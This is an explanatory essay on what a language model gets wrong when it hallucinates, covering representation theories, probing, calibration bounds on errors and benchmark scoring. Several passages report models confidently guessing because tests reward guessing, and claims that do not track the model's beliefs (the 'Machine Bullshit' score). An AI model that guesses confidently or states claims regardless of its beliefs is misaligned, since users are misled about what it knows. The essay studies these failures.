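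The machine case does cause trouble for Gładziejewski's definition of misrepresentation, which requires a false hypothesis to guide actions that reduce prediction error poorly in the system's type of circumstances. If the relevant circumstances are those inside the machine, her actions reduce prediction error perfectly and she misrepresents nothing. That is hard to accept if someone put her in the machine last night. Gładziejewski could say that the relevant circumstances are those of ordinary life, or drop the requirement about prediction error. Kiefer and Hohwy can say more simply that her internal measure is low while her model's probabilities diverge greatly from the actual ones.

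It is less clear that she would be wrong if she had spent her whole life in the machine. Her model would have developed through interacting with the machine, and any resemblance she exploited would be between her model and the processes that generate her inputs. What she calls a dog might be one of those processes, in which case many of her hypotheses would be true. If exploited resemblance determines what a model is about, a system can't easily be wrong about everything from the start.

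Less complete deceptions are easier to expose, and how easy depends on what the deceived system can do. A machine can fool a listener who only records whether Rex and Bella bark by reproducing just four probabilities. If she can also ring either doorbell, the machine has to reproduce the effects of ringing too, and each further action she can take has effects it could get wrong.

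## What does a language model get wrong when it hallucinates?

When AI researchers say that a language model hallucinates, they mean that it produces a plausible false statement, not that it perceives something that isn't there. For example, a model might say that the capital of Australia is Sydney, when it is Canberra. But the false output alone doesn't show that the model has misrepresented anything. After a typesetter's mistake, a printing press can produce the same false sentence without misrepresenting anything itself.

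For a model to misrepresent Australia, something inside it must have content that doesn't fit Australia. The obvious candidates are its vectors, the lists of numbers that make up its internal activity. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the vectors of a model that has learned only from text are ever about things in the world, such as dogs or elections. If they never are, such a model can output false sentences about the world without misrepresenting it.

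### Does the model exploit a resemblance to the world?

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies theories of exploited resemblance to text-only models. Researchers have found many structural matches between these models and the world. For example, prompts that mention similar colours tend to produce similar vectors, so the arrangement of the vectors partly mirrors that of the colours. But structural matches are too common to settle what anything represents. People's use of words such as "turquoise" and "navy" also reflects how the colours are related, so a model may exploit only the match between its vectors and these patterns of word use, and the match with the colours may be a side effect.

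Williams turns Shea's two conditions for exploitation into tests for language models. A relation inside the model passes the test of causal sensitivity if the model's processing responds to it. It passes the test of success relevance if the model's success at its task depends on how closely the relation matches something outside the model. Slight differences in hue between neurons, for example, might happen to mirror something in the environment, but they would fail the test of causal sensitivity because no process in the brain responds to them.

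The main evidence that language models can pass it comes from an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, which Williams describes. They gave language models a prompt that asked for the capital of France, supplied the answer "Paris", and then asked for the capital of Poland. A language model processes its input in layers, each passing vectors to the next. Up to a certain layer, the model would have output "Poland". It then added a particular vector to its activity, which changed the output to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector to the model's activity on other prompts, the output changed from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu".

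The edit often left the output unchanged, although it moved the right capital up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. In 37 per cent of cases it had no effect at all. It failed less often for some other relations, such as the one between a verb and its past tense.

Williams speculates that the model works out the step from "France" to "Paris" and then takes the same step from "Poland". Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two, with "France" at (2, 1) and "Paris" at (2, 4). The step between them is then (0, 3), and adding it to "Poland" at (5, 1) gives (5, 4), where we should find "Warsaw". If the model does this, a relation between vectors affects the output, as causal sensitivity requires. The experiment shows that the added vector has this effect, but not that the model obtains it by comparing "France" with "Paris". In the 37 per cent of cases where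 the edit did nothing, the model may have stored the capital in some other way or not used a general relation at all.

To test success relevance, we need cases where the facts and the patterns of word use differ. Williams thinks that "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". A researcher could shift a model's vectors to match the actual capitals more closely, then shift them to match the patterns of word use instead, and compare the effects on the model's performance. The model exploits whichever match matters more to its performance.

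Chen and colleagues carried out part of this experiment on two models in 2023. They found directions in the models' activity that corresponded to latitude and longitude, and pushed the activity for each city away from the city's true coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the country the city was in. Pushing the activity towards the true coordinates helped only slightly. As Williams points out, the researchers didn't make a similar change to the activity's match with word use, so we can't tell whether that match matters more or less than the match with real locations.

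### Is "Warsaw" an error?

The experiment also needs a standard of success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people have heard the news, so most still write that the capital is Warsaw, and nobody has retrained the model. If the model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", that is an error if its task is to state the capital, but correct if its task is to predict how people will continue the sentence.

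Williams uses the model's training to decide between these tasks. He follows Shea, who holds that a system's tasks depend on which outcomes have reinforced its behaviour. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token, and nothing checks whether the resulting sentence is true.

Suppose that writers complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" 60 per cent of the time and "Canberra" 40 per cent of the time. Pretraining penalises a model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token. A model that matches these frequencies has an average penalty of 0.673. A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01 has an average penalty of 2.767, so pretraining would move it away from the correct answer.

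Many developers then train the model on human ratings. People compare pairs of outputs, a second network learns to predict which output they will prefer, and its predictions serve as a reward signal for the language model. Developers may ask the raters to judge how helpful, honest and harmless each output is. A rater who knows the capital of Australia will mark down "Sydney" because it is false. The falsehood then helps explain why the model stops producing that output. Williams concludes that such training can give a model the task of giving true answers.

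*The Polite Liar* (2025) objects that human raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth. This seems too strong, since raters do notice some falsehoods. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* objects more carefully that training on human ratings directs a model's representations towards what people believe. For example, raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would keep rewarding "Warsaw".

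Williams could reply that the frog's task is to catch flies because flies fed its ancestors. Similarly, raters' beliefs about capitals have usually been true, so perhaps the model's task is to state the truth. But a pellet never fed a frog, whereas a falsehood that raters believe earns the model the same reward as a truth. This difference favours the objection wherever raters rely on what they already believe.

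Training on checked answers can remove this dependence on belief. For example, developers can give a model arithmetic problems and reward it only when a program confirms the result. If the model outputs 418 for 17 × 24, it gets no reward, even if a rater would find its working convincing, because the product is 408. How much this helps depends on the checker. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, a program that compared answers with last year's list would still reward "Warsaw", while one that consulted an up-to-date official register would reward "Kraków".

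Even a model whose only task is to predict text might, as Williams allows, represent the actual capitals, because knowing them could help it predict what people write. After the move to Kraków, such a model would misrepresent Poland's capital while succeeding at its task.

### When is an internal state wrong?

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity in a language model represents some property of the input. The activity must carry information about the property. The model must use that information to perform its task. And the activity must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property.

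Harding includes the last criterion because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Suppose BERT, a language model from 2018, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation would be that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some state of BERT can misrepresent the word's part of speech. If none of BERT's activity carried information about parts of speech, BERT would have no representation of them, rather than a false one.

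Harding also describes how to test the explanation. Researchers first train probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a model's vectors. Suppose the probes assign a probability of 0.1 to "waltzes" being a noun. The researchers then edit the vector until that probability is 0.8. The KL divergence of the truth from the probes' output falls from 2.303 to 0.223 nats. The edit has to leave the outputs for other properties, such as whether the word is singular or plural, almost unchanged. If BERT now gives a higher probability to "grammatical", the original vector misrepresented the word. Harding presents this test as an ideal that real experiments can only approximate, since nobody can check every other property.

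Under the test, a vector misrepresents something if correcting it improves performance on a task, and Harding stipulates the task. In the Polish example, changing a vector from Warsaw to Kraków would improve the output if the task is to state the capital, but worsen it if the task is to predict text. To apply the test to facts about the world, we therefore also need something like Williams's account of which task a model has.

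Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that these models have representations but rejects Harding's third criterion, that a representation must be able to misrepresent. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, so failure needn't come from misrepresentation. A driver who stays on the highways can succeed with a map that gets only the highways right, so a largely inaccurate map can still be useful. Yetman concludes that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself and needn't be part of the definition of representation. The examples do show that we can't infer an internal error from a false output. But they also assume that a map can be accurate or inaccurate however the driver uses it, which is all Harding's criterion requires. Without that assumption, we couldn't ask whether a hallucinating model has misrepresented anything.

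### What correlations miss

Wentworth and Petersen argue in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* that most research on the inner workings of AI models looks for correlations, which leaves no room for misrepresentation. Suppose a network has a vector for horses that also activates on a picture of a cow at night. A researcher looking for a vector that is active only when horses are present will overlook this one or conclude that it represents a mixture of things. But it may represent only horses and misrepresent the cow as a horse. Fodor's disjunction problem is therefore a practical problem for anyone trying to interpret a model's vectors.

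Petersen also compares a language model to Wikipedia, which misrepresents the world only through its readers. If a model outputs that the earth is flat, its users can call this a hallucination. But by the model's own standard, which is predicting the next token, it may be doing well.

The remedy Wentworth and Petersen describe is to ask what training has optimised a vector to do, an appeal to function like Millikan's. They don't insist that this is the best solution. One reader of their dialogue suggested looking at predictions instead. The horse vector would then be mistaken if it led the network to predict that a torch pointed at the animal would reveal a horse, and the torch revealed a cow. This resembles Gładziejewski's account of how a system discovers its errors. A text-only model can't see what a torch reveals, but its predictions can be tested against the text that follows. If the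 model has registered the cow in a story as a horse, it will give too low a probability to the word "mooed". That would show that it was wrong about the story, though not about any real animal.

The complaint about correlations is justified for studies that only read a model's activity. But Harding had already proposed a test for misrepresentation, and Beckmann and colleagues edited the activity of their Manhattan transformer to find out how the model went wrong.

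### Four ways to output "Sydney"

A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia could have gone wrong in at least four ways.

A language model that hallucinates may have a faulty internal model. If its vectors relate Australia to Sydney as they relate France to Paris, and the language model uses that relation, it has something like a map with a town in the wrong place. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) report a fault of this kind in models that learn to predict several tokens ahead. This training can encourage shortcuts in the model's internal states that break the rules of its environment, which the researchers call structural hallucinations. They tested a remedy on data that included Manhattan taxi rides, and reduced the problem by tying the model's predictions to the true sequence of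 hidden states.

A language model may misapply a sound internal model. Suppose the question follows a long conversation about Australian states, and the language model registers it as being about New South Wales, whose capital is Sydney. It relates both Australia and New South Wales to the right cities, but it is wrong about which one the user asked about. Similarly, the Manhattan transformer that learned from random walks had an accurate map but sometimes lost track of its position.

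When a model hallucinates, its internal state may be accurate and only its output false. Williams imagines a prompt that calls for text in the style of someone who knows little geography. A model could start from the actual capital of Australia and then adjust its output away from the truth, because such a person would probably get it wrong. The result is fiction if the user asked for such a character. If the user wanted a fact, and the model picked up the style from a badly informed question, the result is a hallucination, even though the model represents Australia accurately.

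Or the model may have learned only that "Sydney" often follows "Australia", and have no internal state that represents the relation between a country and its capital. Its vectors might accurately represent these patterns of word use. The output would then be false even though no state in the model misrepresented Australia.

Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, explains hallucination in general along these lines, arguing that current models have no internal representation of propositions, the things that can be true or false, so truth can't constrain what they generate. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) goes further and argues that a transformer can't know anything, and so can't be mistaken about anything. If so, all hallucinations belong to this last case.

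Such a sweeping claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence that some transformers use internal states that track their surroundings, as the Manhattan transformer did with the taxi's location. Yetman describes another transformer, which learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The researchers left a quarter of the game's possible lines of play out of its training, and its moves were still legal 99.98 per cent of the time in tests on all kinds of games. It couldn't have done this by recalling memorised games. But both transformers dealt with small worlds with strict rules, and their success doesn't show that a language model has a similar representation of every fact it is asked about.

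### How could we tell the cases apart?

The easiest test is to ask the same question in other ways. If the internal model is faulty, the error should persist when the question is reworded and affect related outputs, so the language model should also put Australia's parliament in Sydney. If the language model misapplied sound information or adopted someone's style, it should answer "Canberra" when asked plainly in a new conversation. Because the error disappears in both of these cases, researchers have to read and edit the language model's activity to tell them apart, as Harding proposes. Outputs alone can mislead, as they did about the Manhattan transformer's map.

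| What went wrong | What probes should read | What should correct the output |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty internal model | Sydney as Australia's capital, however the user asks | Changing the stored relation |
| Sound model, misapplied | A question about New South Wales | Changing which place the question is about |
| Sound state, false output | Canberra as Australia's capital | Changing the prompt or the later processing |
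| No relevant representation | Nothing about capitals that the model uses | Further training, or a source to consult |

If a model names the wrong capital for Australia even though its internal vector for the capital is correct, the vector is not a misrepresentation by Harding's test, because editing it can't improve the output. The error comes from how the model uses the vector afterwards.

It is hardest to show that a model has no relevant representation. A probe may fail because the researchers trained it on the wrong layer, or because the model stores the information in a form the probe can't read. A probe can also succeed by accident. Landau and Keren describe a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that the number of accidental correlations between a model's activity and any property grows with the size of the model. When Gröger and colleagues allowed for this, many similarities that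 others had reported between models disappeared. An edit that changes the output in the expected way is therefore much better evidence than a probe alone.

### Is the output indifferent to truth?

Some philosophers think it is misleading to look for an error behind a hallucination. Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth and that its output is "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter, such as a student who hasn't done the reading and wants to sound knowledgeable, doesn't care whether what he says is true and may be right by luck. Routledge (2025) replies to Hicks and colleagues in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*

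The argument doesn't depend on whether a chatbot has intentions. A chatbot without intentions doesn't intend to tell the truth, and any intentions it does have come from its designers, who made it to produce convincing text. On this view a hallucination isn't a malfunction, because the model produces its true sentences in the same way as its false ones. The word "hallucination" wrongly suggests that the model was trying to describe the world and failed.

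*Machine Bullshit* (2025) tries to measure this indifference by comparing a model's claims with an estimate of its beliefs. The score is 1 minus the strength of their correlation, so a score of 1 means that the claims don't depend on the beliefs. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o scored 0.987 when the prompt contained unwelcome facts, such as that an investment fund was very risky. A low score wouldn't prove that a model was honest, because a systematic liar's claims also depend on its beliefs.

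The best reply is that indifference concerns what an output is for, while misrepresentation concerns the content of an internal state. A car salesman may not care whether what he tells customers is true, but he still has accurate or inaccurate beliefs about the car's mileage. Similarly, a model whose only task is to produce likely text may represent the actual capitals in order to do so. The score in *Machine Bullshit* assumes something like this, since it compares the model's claims with its beliefs. If those estimates of belief are sound, a high score fits a model with accurate internal states and false outputs better than one that doesn't represent the facts. *Does ChatGPT have a mind?* (2024) also concludes that language models have robust internal representations, but leaves open whether they have the stable dispositions to act that intentions require.

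The charge that language models are indifferent to truth is more convincing for some kinds of training than for others. It fits pretraining well, because pretraining does not reward truth as such. It fits training on human ratings less well, because raters catch some falsehoods. It seems wrong about a model that developers rewarded only when a program confirmed its arithmetic, because the truth of an answer then determined whether training made it more likely.

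## Does training a language model to predict text reduce its false statements?

Training a language model to predict text does not always reduce its false statements. Pretraining rewards the model for giving high probability to text that people wrote, whether or not that text is true. Most of what people write about birthdays or capital cities is true, and a model that perfectly matched perfectly true text would give no probability to anything false. Before it reaches that limit, though, a model can improve its predictions by making more false statements.

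### What pretraining minimises

Let d(x) be the probability of a piece of text x in the source of the training data, and m(x) the probability that the model gives it. Pretraining reduces the average of −log m(x), which engineers call the cross-entropy loss. This average splits into two parts, just as the average error of a system predicting barks did:

−Σ d(x) log m(x) = −Σ d(x) log d(x) + Σ d(x) log [d(x) / m(x)]

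The first part of the loss is the entropy of the text, which no model can reduce, so pretraining can lower the loss only by lowering the second part, KL(text||model). In the example of Australia's capital, the model that matched writers' 60 per cent for "Sydney" had a loss of 0.673 nats, all of it entropy. The model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 had a loss of 2.767 nats, of which 2.094 was divergence.

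This divergence has the same form as Hinton and Sejnowski's G, with text in place of the patterns on the network's visible units. Kiefer and Hohwy rejected G as a measure of misrepresentation because it compares only inputs, not their causes. The Australian example supports their objection, since the divergence is zero for a model that outputs "Sydney" most of the time.

If all the text is true, a model's divergence from the text limits how often the model can be wrong. If the model gives false statements a total probability of err, only 1 − err remains for the true statements. Its divergence is then at least −log(1 − err), the value it has when it divides this remainder exactly as the text does. A divergence of 0.01 nats per statement therefore allows an error rate of at most 1 per cent.

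KL(text||model) averages over the text that occurs, so it penalises a model heavily for assigning low probability to true statements and only lightly for assigning high probability to false ones. Suppose one model gives a fifth of its probability to false statements and is otherwise accurate. Its divergence is −log 0.8, or 0.223 nats. A second model gives false statements no probability, but assigns a hundredth of the true text a total probability of one in a trillion. Its divergence is 0.220 nats, so the two models are about equally good by the standard of pretraining.

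### Does a transformer infer hidden causes?

Kiefer and Hohwy's measures compare distributions over hidden causes, and it isn't obvious that a language model has such distributions. A transformer outputs probabilities for the next token. Its design doesn't separate a prior from a likelihood, or an estimate q(h) from the posterior p(h|e) it is supposed to approximate.

One proposal finds something like a posterior in the way these models respond to prompts. If a prompt contains three English words, each followed by its French translation, a language model can often translate a fourth without any change to its parameters. In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that this ability, called in-context learning, is implicit Bayesian inference. On their view, the model uses the prompt to infer what kind of document it is continuing. If h is the kind of document and e is the text so far,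 an ideal predictor satisfies:

P(next token | e) = Σ P(next token | h, e) × P(h | e)

Suppose half of all documents come from careful writers, who name Canberra as Australia's capital 99 per cent of the time, and half from careless writers, who do so 20 per cent of the time. With no other evidence, the ideal predictor gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.595. Now suppose the document has already named Istanbul as the capital of Turkey, a mistake that careless writers make 30 per cent of the time and careful writers 1 per cent. The probability that the writer is careless rises to 0.97, and the probability of "Canberra" falls to 0.23. The predictor has learned something true about the text's hidden cause, which here is the writer rather than the city, but its answer about Australia is now more likely to be false.

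The equation also holds for any predictor that matches the text, whether or not anything inside it represents h. Editing a transformer's internal activity, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi's position, could show whether it has an estimate q(h). Even if it does, the internal measure also requires a posterior from the same model. According to Kiefer and Hohwy, a second set of connections in the brain implements the generative model that determines this posterior, but a transformer has no obvious counterpart. For artificial text with known hidden causes, we could calculate the posterior ourselves, but it would come from our description of the text rather than from the transformer.

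### Why true text can lead to false statements

Suppose that the training text and new text from the same source always give people's birthdays correctly. In the new text, 80 per cent of cases are about people whose birthdays the model has learned, and 20 per cent are about people whose birthdays never appeared in training. Each person has only one birthday, so the entropy is zero and the whole loss is divergence. The table compares four models, all of which are right about the first group.

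| What the model does with an unseen person | False statements | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives all 365 dates equal probability | 19.9% | 1.18 |
| Outputs "I don't know" 99% of the time, and otherwise a random date | 0.2% | 2.10 |
| Always outputs "I don't know" | 0 | Infinite |
| Gives the right date, from information the others lack | 0 | 0 |

The second model makes a hundredth as many false statements as the first but has a higher loss, so pretraining would move it towards the first. People who write down birthdays usually know them. A model that imitates these writers has to give dates as often as they do, even for birthdays it has no information about. Adding "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't remove the problem, because the model would learn to abstain as often as the writers do, and the facts they don't know may not be the ones it has no information about.

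A model that only repeated sentences from true training text would never state a falsehood. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use this case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to show that language models don't have to err. But such a model would give every new sentence a probability of zero, so its loss on new text would be infinite. To predict text it hasn't seen, a model has to assign probability to sentences that are plausible given what it has learned, and some of those are false.

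The first model in the table is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days when she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala first connected calibration with false statements in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They proved a lower bound on how often a calibrated model can be expected to hallucinate about facts that follow no pattern, even under ideal conditions. Their 2025 paper with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang extends the result to models that answer prompts and can abstain.

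### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues prove their more general bound by turning a language model into a classifier. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. The classifier then takes a test in which half the statements come from the training source, which they assume contains no errors, and the other half are errors chosen at random. It labels a statement valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Write err for the probability that the language model generates an error, and err_iiv for the classifier's misclassification rate on this "is it valid?" test. Then:

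err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with birthdays, where each correct date has 364 incorrect alternatives. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training source that does.

An example shows why misclassification leads to false output. Suppose 30 per cent of the true text consists of statements that the model puts below the threshold. The classifier wrongly rejects them, and since true text makes up half the test, its misclassification rate is 15 per cent. If δ is zero, the model must also give 30 per cent of its own probability to statements below the threshold. Each true statement among them gets at most 1/|E|, and with 364 errors for each true statement, the true ones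 can take up at most 0.3 per cent in total. At least 29.7 per cent of the model's output is therefore false, which is about twice the classifier's misclassification rate. The factor of 2 also applies to false statements above the threshold, which add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why pretraining should make δ small. Suppose 80 per cent of the model's output lies above the threshold but only 70 per cent of the text does. Scaling down the model's probabilities for those statements until the shares match would reduce the loss by 0.028 nats. More generally, δ is the magnitude of the loss's slope with respect to such a rescaling, so whenever δ isn't zero, a simple adjustment would improve the model's predictions. A model doesn't need knowledge to have a small δ, since one that gave every statement the same probability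 would have a δ of zero.

The inequality allows a model to avoid errors if it is badly calibrated. For example, a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else, makes no errors but predicts text very poorly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, therefore rejects the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The bound applies to models just after pretraining, and developers can then train them to abstain.

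### Birthdays that appear only once

To apply the bound to birthdays, we need to know how often a model will have to produce a birthday that was missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method devised by Alan Turing. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, in which 40 celebrities appear 20 times each and 200 other people appear once each. The singleton rate, which is the share of statements about people who appear only once, is 20 per cent. Turing's method uses this rate as an estimate of the probability that the next statement will be about someone new, because a source that has produced many names only once probably has many more new names to come.

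The bound implies that a calibrated model should then hallucinate on at least about 20 per cent of birthdays. The number of people who appear once indicates how many others never appeared at all. The model may have learned the birthdays of those who appear once, so they aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe this as a case in which 20 per cent of "birthday facts" appear exactly once, but their definition divides by the number of statements rather than people. In the example above, 83 per cent of the people appear only once.

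The exact theorem, which holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent, is:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for an unrepresentative sample. If δ is zero and sr is 20 per cent, the error rate must be at least 7.7 per cent with a million examples and at least 18 per cent with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that with 100 million examples, an efficient algorithm can very probably produce a calibrated model with an error rate of at most 20.1 per cent. So for large samples, the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate that calibration allows.

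The theorem assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others, which is a good approximation for birthdays but not for most facts. A model whose training data never identified a province's capital may still do much better than chance by naming the province's largest city.

Some common hallucinations also need a different explanation. Most book and article titles appear many times in text, so the singleton rate for references should be low, yet language models have often invented references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, suggests that the models represent such titles poorly, even though the titles appeared in training. It also reports that a follow-up study by Miao and Kearns largely confirms the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

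Kalai and colleagues give two clearer examples of poor models. When they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Language models receive this word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes it hard for them to count its letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out before answering, gave the right answer of 1. The other example, which Kiefer and Hohwy would call underfitted, is an old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. If a sentence about a woman should end "out of her mind" and one about a man should end "out of his mind", the model has to treat them alike after "out of", so it will be wrong at least half the time.

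*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) treats a language as a set of strings and studies whether an algorithm can generate new strings from it after seeing examples. It proves that, for some collections of languages, an adversary can choose the language and the order of the examples so that a given algorithm never generates a correct string. Because the adversary exploits the particular algorithm, this worst-case result doesn't predict how often a model trained on ordinary text will be wrong.

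### When guessing earns more than "I don't know"

After pretraining, developers train their models further, partly to reduce hallucination. This further training doesn't have to preserve calibration. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, the pretrained model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning. The bound therefore doesn't explain why finished models still hallucinate.

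Kalai and colleagues also claim that most tests of language models reward guessing. A typical test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, compared with 0 for saying "I don't know". Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that training which penalises "I don't know" as much as an error destroys a model's calibration and encourages confident guesses.

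They propose deducting L points for a wrong answer and telling the model so in the question. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining scores 0, so the model should answer only when p, its probability of being right, is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3, for example, it should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

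| Probability of being correct | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty, every score in the table is positive, so answering is always better than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some credit but might still score an abstention below a fair answer that contained false claims.

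The 2026 version, published in *Nature*, adds evidence from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6 per cent of them and wrong on 76.8 per cent. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0 per cent and wrong on 20.8 per cent, because it declined to answer most of the questions. o4-mini is the better model by accuracy, but if each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2.

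The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four leading models of the time. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This lowered all four models' accuracy on the ordinary test, with GPT-5's falling from 49 to 42 per cent. But when the question stated a penalty of 1, the method raised all four scores, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had a reason to reject a method that reduced false statements.

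This experiment shows which models the scores favour, but not how much they have influenced developers, who also have commercial reasons to want reliable models. The proposal also has practical limits. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state how confident they want an answer to be, so a model could do well on tests with stated penalties and still misjudge how much confidence a user wants. Sorting answers into correct, incorrect and abstaining also leaves out hedged answers, such as "probably in autumn".

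### How often do current models hallucinate?

Some public tests now penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of factual recall with a net score from −100 to 100, where 0 means a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54), followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46). Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 per cent.

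The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among responses that weren't fully correct. The lowest rates were 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14 per cent for Command A+. Because the rate excludes correct answers, a model that got 90 per cent of questions right and the rest wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100 per cent, although only a tenth of its answers would be false.

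If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description suggests, we can roughly compare two of the leading models. Fable 5.1 was right on 68 per cent of questions, wrong on 22 per cent and gave partial answers or none on 10 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59 per cent and wrong on about 5 per cent. If each wrong answer subtracted 3 points instead of 1, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

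Low hallucination rates were less common earlier in the year. In the spring, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis reported was 17 per cent, for a version of Grok 4.20. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then had the highest accuracy, 57 per cent, but its hallucination rate was 86 per cent, according to *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), an arrowtsx.dev blog post that quotes the benchmark's results. Those two figures imply that it answered about 37 per cent of all questions incorrectly. The spring results are only roughly comparable with November's, because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

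A model can also have a low hallucination rate without answering many questions correctly. In another set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1 per cent, but was not among the three most accurate.

Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card, a document describing a model's tests, that the newer Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it has to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic also describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. We would expect this behaviour if training had rewarded guesses, though the finding doesn't establish the cause.

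### False answers from accurate probabilities

When a calibrated model has no information about a person's birthday, it gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is close to the actual frequency among such people. Kiefer and Hohwy's account therefore implies that the model is ignorant of the birthday but doesn't misrepresent it, like the person who can't see whether an animal is a dog or a sheep, and this seems right.

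But a divergence compares whole distributions, while a model that answers a question has to output one sentence. If it picks a date at random for the stranger's birthday, its answer will be false 99.7 per cent of the time, even though its probabilities were correct. A second model with the same probabilities for the dates, and therefore the same divergence over birthdays, could output "I don't know" and avoid hallucinating.

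When Kalai and colleagues added an instruction to the SimpleQA questions telling GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, its wrong answers rose from 20.8 to 76.7 per cent, while its right answers rose only from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent. The instruction gave the model no new information about the questions and did not change its parameters.

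## Can a language model detect its own errors?

When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, it answered many questions that it otherwise declined, and it got about nine in ten of them wrong. Something in the model must therefore distinguish, at least roughly, between questions it can and can't answer. Whether this counts as detecting its own errors depends on what detection requires.

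### Tracking, use and contact

Gładziejewski adapts from Bickhard the condition that a system be able to detect its own misrepresentations. This condition combines three requirements. The system must have a signal that tends to be stronger when the system is wrong. The system itself must use the signal, so that it affects what the system does next. And the signal must come from contact with what the system represents, as sensory input does in perception.

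Gładziejewski's toy car passes all three tests, because a wrong map makes it bump into the real track more often, and enough bumps make it choose another map. The car would fail the test of use if its sensors sent their readings only to an engineer's laptop. It would fail the test of contact if the sensors were on the miniature track where it rehearses, because their readings would show only how well the map fitted the rehearsal.

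### Why writing text produces no error about the world

During training, a language model predicts each token of text that people wrote, and its error is measured against the actual token. After releasing a model, developers usually keep its parameters fixed, and when it answers a question there is no human-written text to compare its answer with. The software picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the text the model receives next, so each new token in the model's input is its own previous output.

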